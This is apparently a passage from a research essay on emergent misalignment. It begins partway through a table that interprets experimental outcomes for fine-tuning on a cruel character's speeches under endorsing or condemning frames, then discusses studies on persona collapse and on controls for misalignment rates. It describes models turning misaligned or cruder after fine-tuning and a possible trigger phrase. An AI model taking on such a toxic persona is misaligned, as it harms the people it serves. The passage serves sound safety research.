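|---|---|---|
| C(endorsing) is clear and C(condemning) much smaller, in conduct and direction | Author inference | The condemning frame may only have made the speech easier to predict |
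| Both content effects are clear and equal | Word association | The model may not have noticed the disapproval |
| Both are near zero, though the models can reproduce the speech | Quoted character | The material may be too weak to change any model |
| Rates differ between frames, but the content effects are equal | None of the three; the narrators' opinions probably influenced the Assistant | A different scale may give a different answer |
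| Content effects are near zero on ordinary questions and large on prompts like the documents | Quoted character, with Harrow's manner confined to familiar settings | A particular phrase may act as a trigger |
| The direction shifts but conduct doesn't change | None until steering works | The questions may miss the change, or the direction may track something else |
| Conduct gets worse but the direction doesn't shift | Weak support for word association | The persona may lie along a new direction, or the model may have lost some other ability |
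| C(condemning) is larger than C(endorsing) | None of the three | The model may have learned to connect disapproval with cruelty |

The added training conditions, such as the one that puts the judgement only after the speech, can address some of these doubts.

A model's internal shift toward a persona may not match its behaviour, even when both are measured correctly. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) altered what models store about earlier text. Two interventions brought the internal state about equally close to a target persona, but the models' writing differed in vocabulary and in how strongly it showed the persona. The study limits this claim to the small set of interventions it tested, but that is enough to show that measuring the persona shift can't replace a behavioural test.

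If conduct gets worse but the toxic-persona direction doesn't change, the model may have become worse at keeping characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports tests in which models answered a morality questionnaire in character. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. None of the four showed a detectable loss of general knowledge after insecure code.

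Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning itself. The same questionnaire would be useful for Harrow's models, as long as the experimenter compares the effects of harmful and harmless passages. If the harmful passages made every character cruder, a higher misalignment rate wouldn't by itself show that the Assistant had become more like Harrow.

### The demand for stronger evidence

Gupta and colleagues argue that research on human-like failures in AI, such as deception and emergent misalignment, often claims more than its evidence supports. They point to small sets of questions, unreliable judges and missing controls. Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10.

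Their own experiments show why controls matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. After training on 200 harmless answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and similar subjects, the figure was 4.5%. Another study had found 4.0% after training on misaligned code. The researchers don't claim to know why harmless data has this effect, but loss of earlier safety training is one possibility. If training on Harrow's speeches in the kitchen documents produced a misalignment rate of 5%, we therefore couldn't attribute it to their cruelty without comparing it with the rate after training on the harmless speeches.

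They distinguish three kinds of evidence. *Behavioural* evidence shows what a model does in a stated test. *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences. Showing harm to people usually requires studying people. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and it requires an intervention and tests of rival explanations. A study does not have to work through all three in order, because the evidence it needs depends on its claim.

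The narrator experiment changes the training documents, so it could show that a frame caused a difference in misalignment. Showing that the toxic persona was responsible would also require blocking the persona direction during training and checking that the content effect shrinks, while blocking a random direction leaves it unchanged. No judge model can determine whether a colder Assistant discourages real apprentices.

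Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further tests, so long as nobody describes it as settled. They add that the right standard of evidence depends on the consequences of being wrong in each direction. Here, developers who wrongly conclude that disapproval protects a model may train on cruel text that makes it worse, while those who wrongly conclude that it doesn't may discard novels and histories that would have done no harm.
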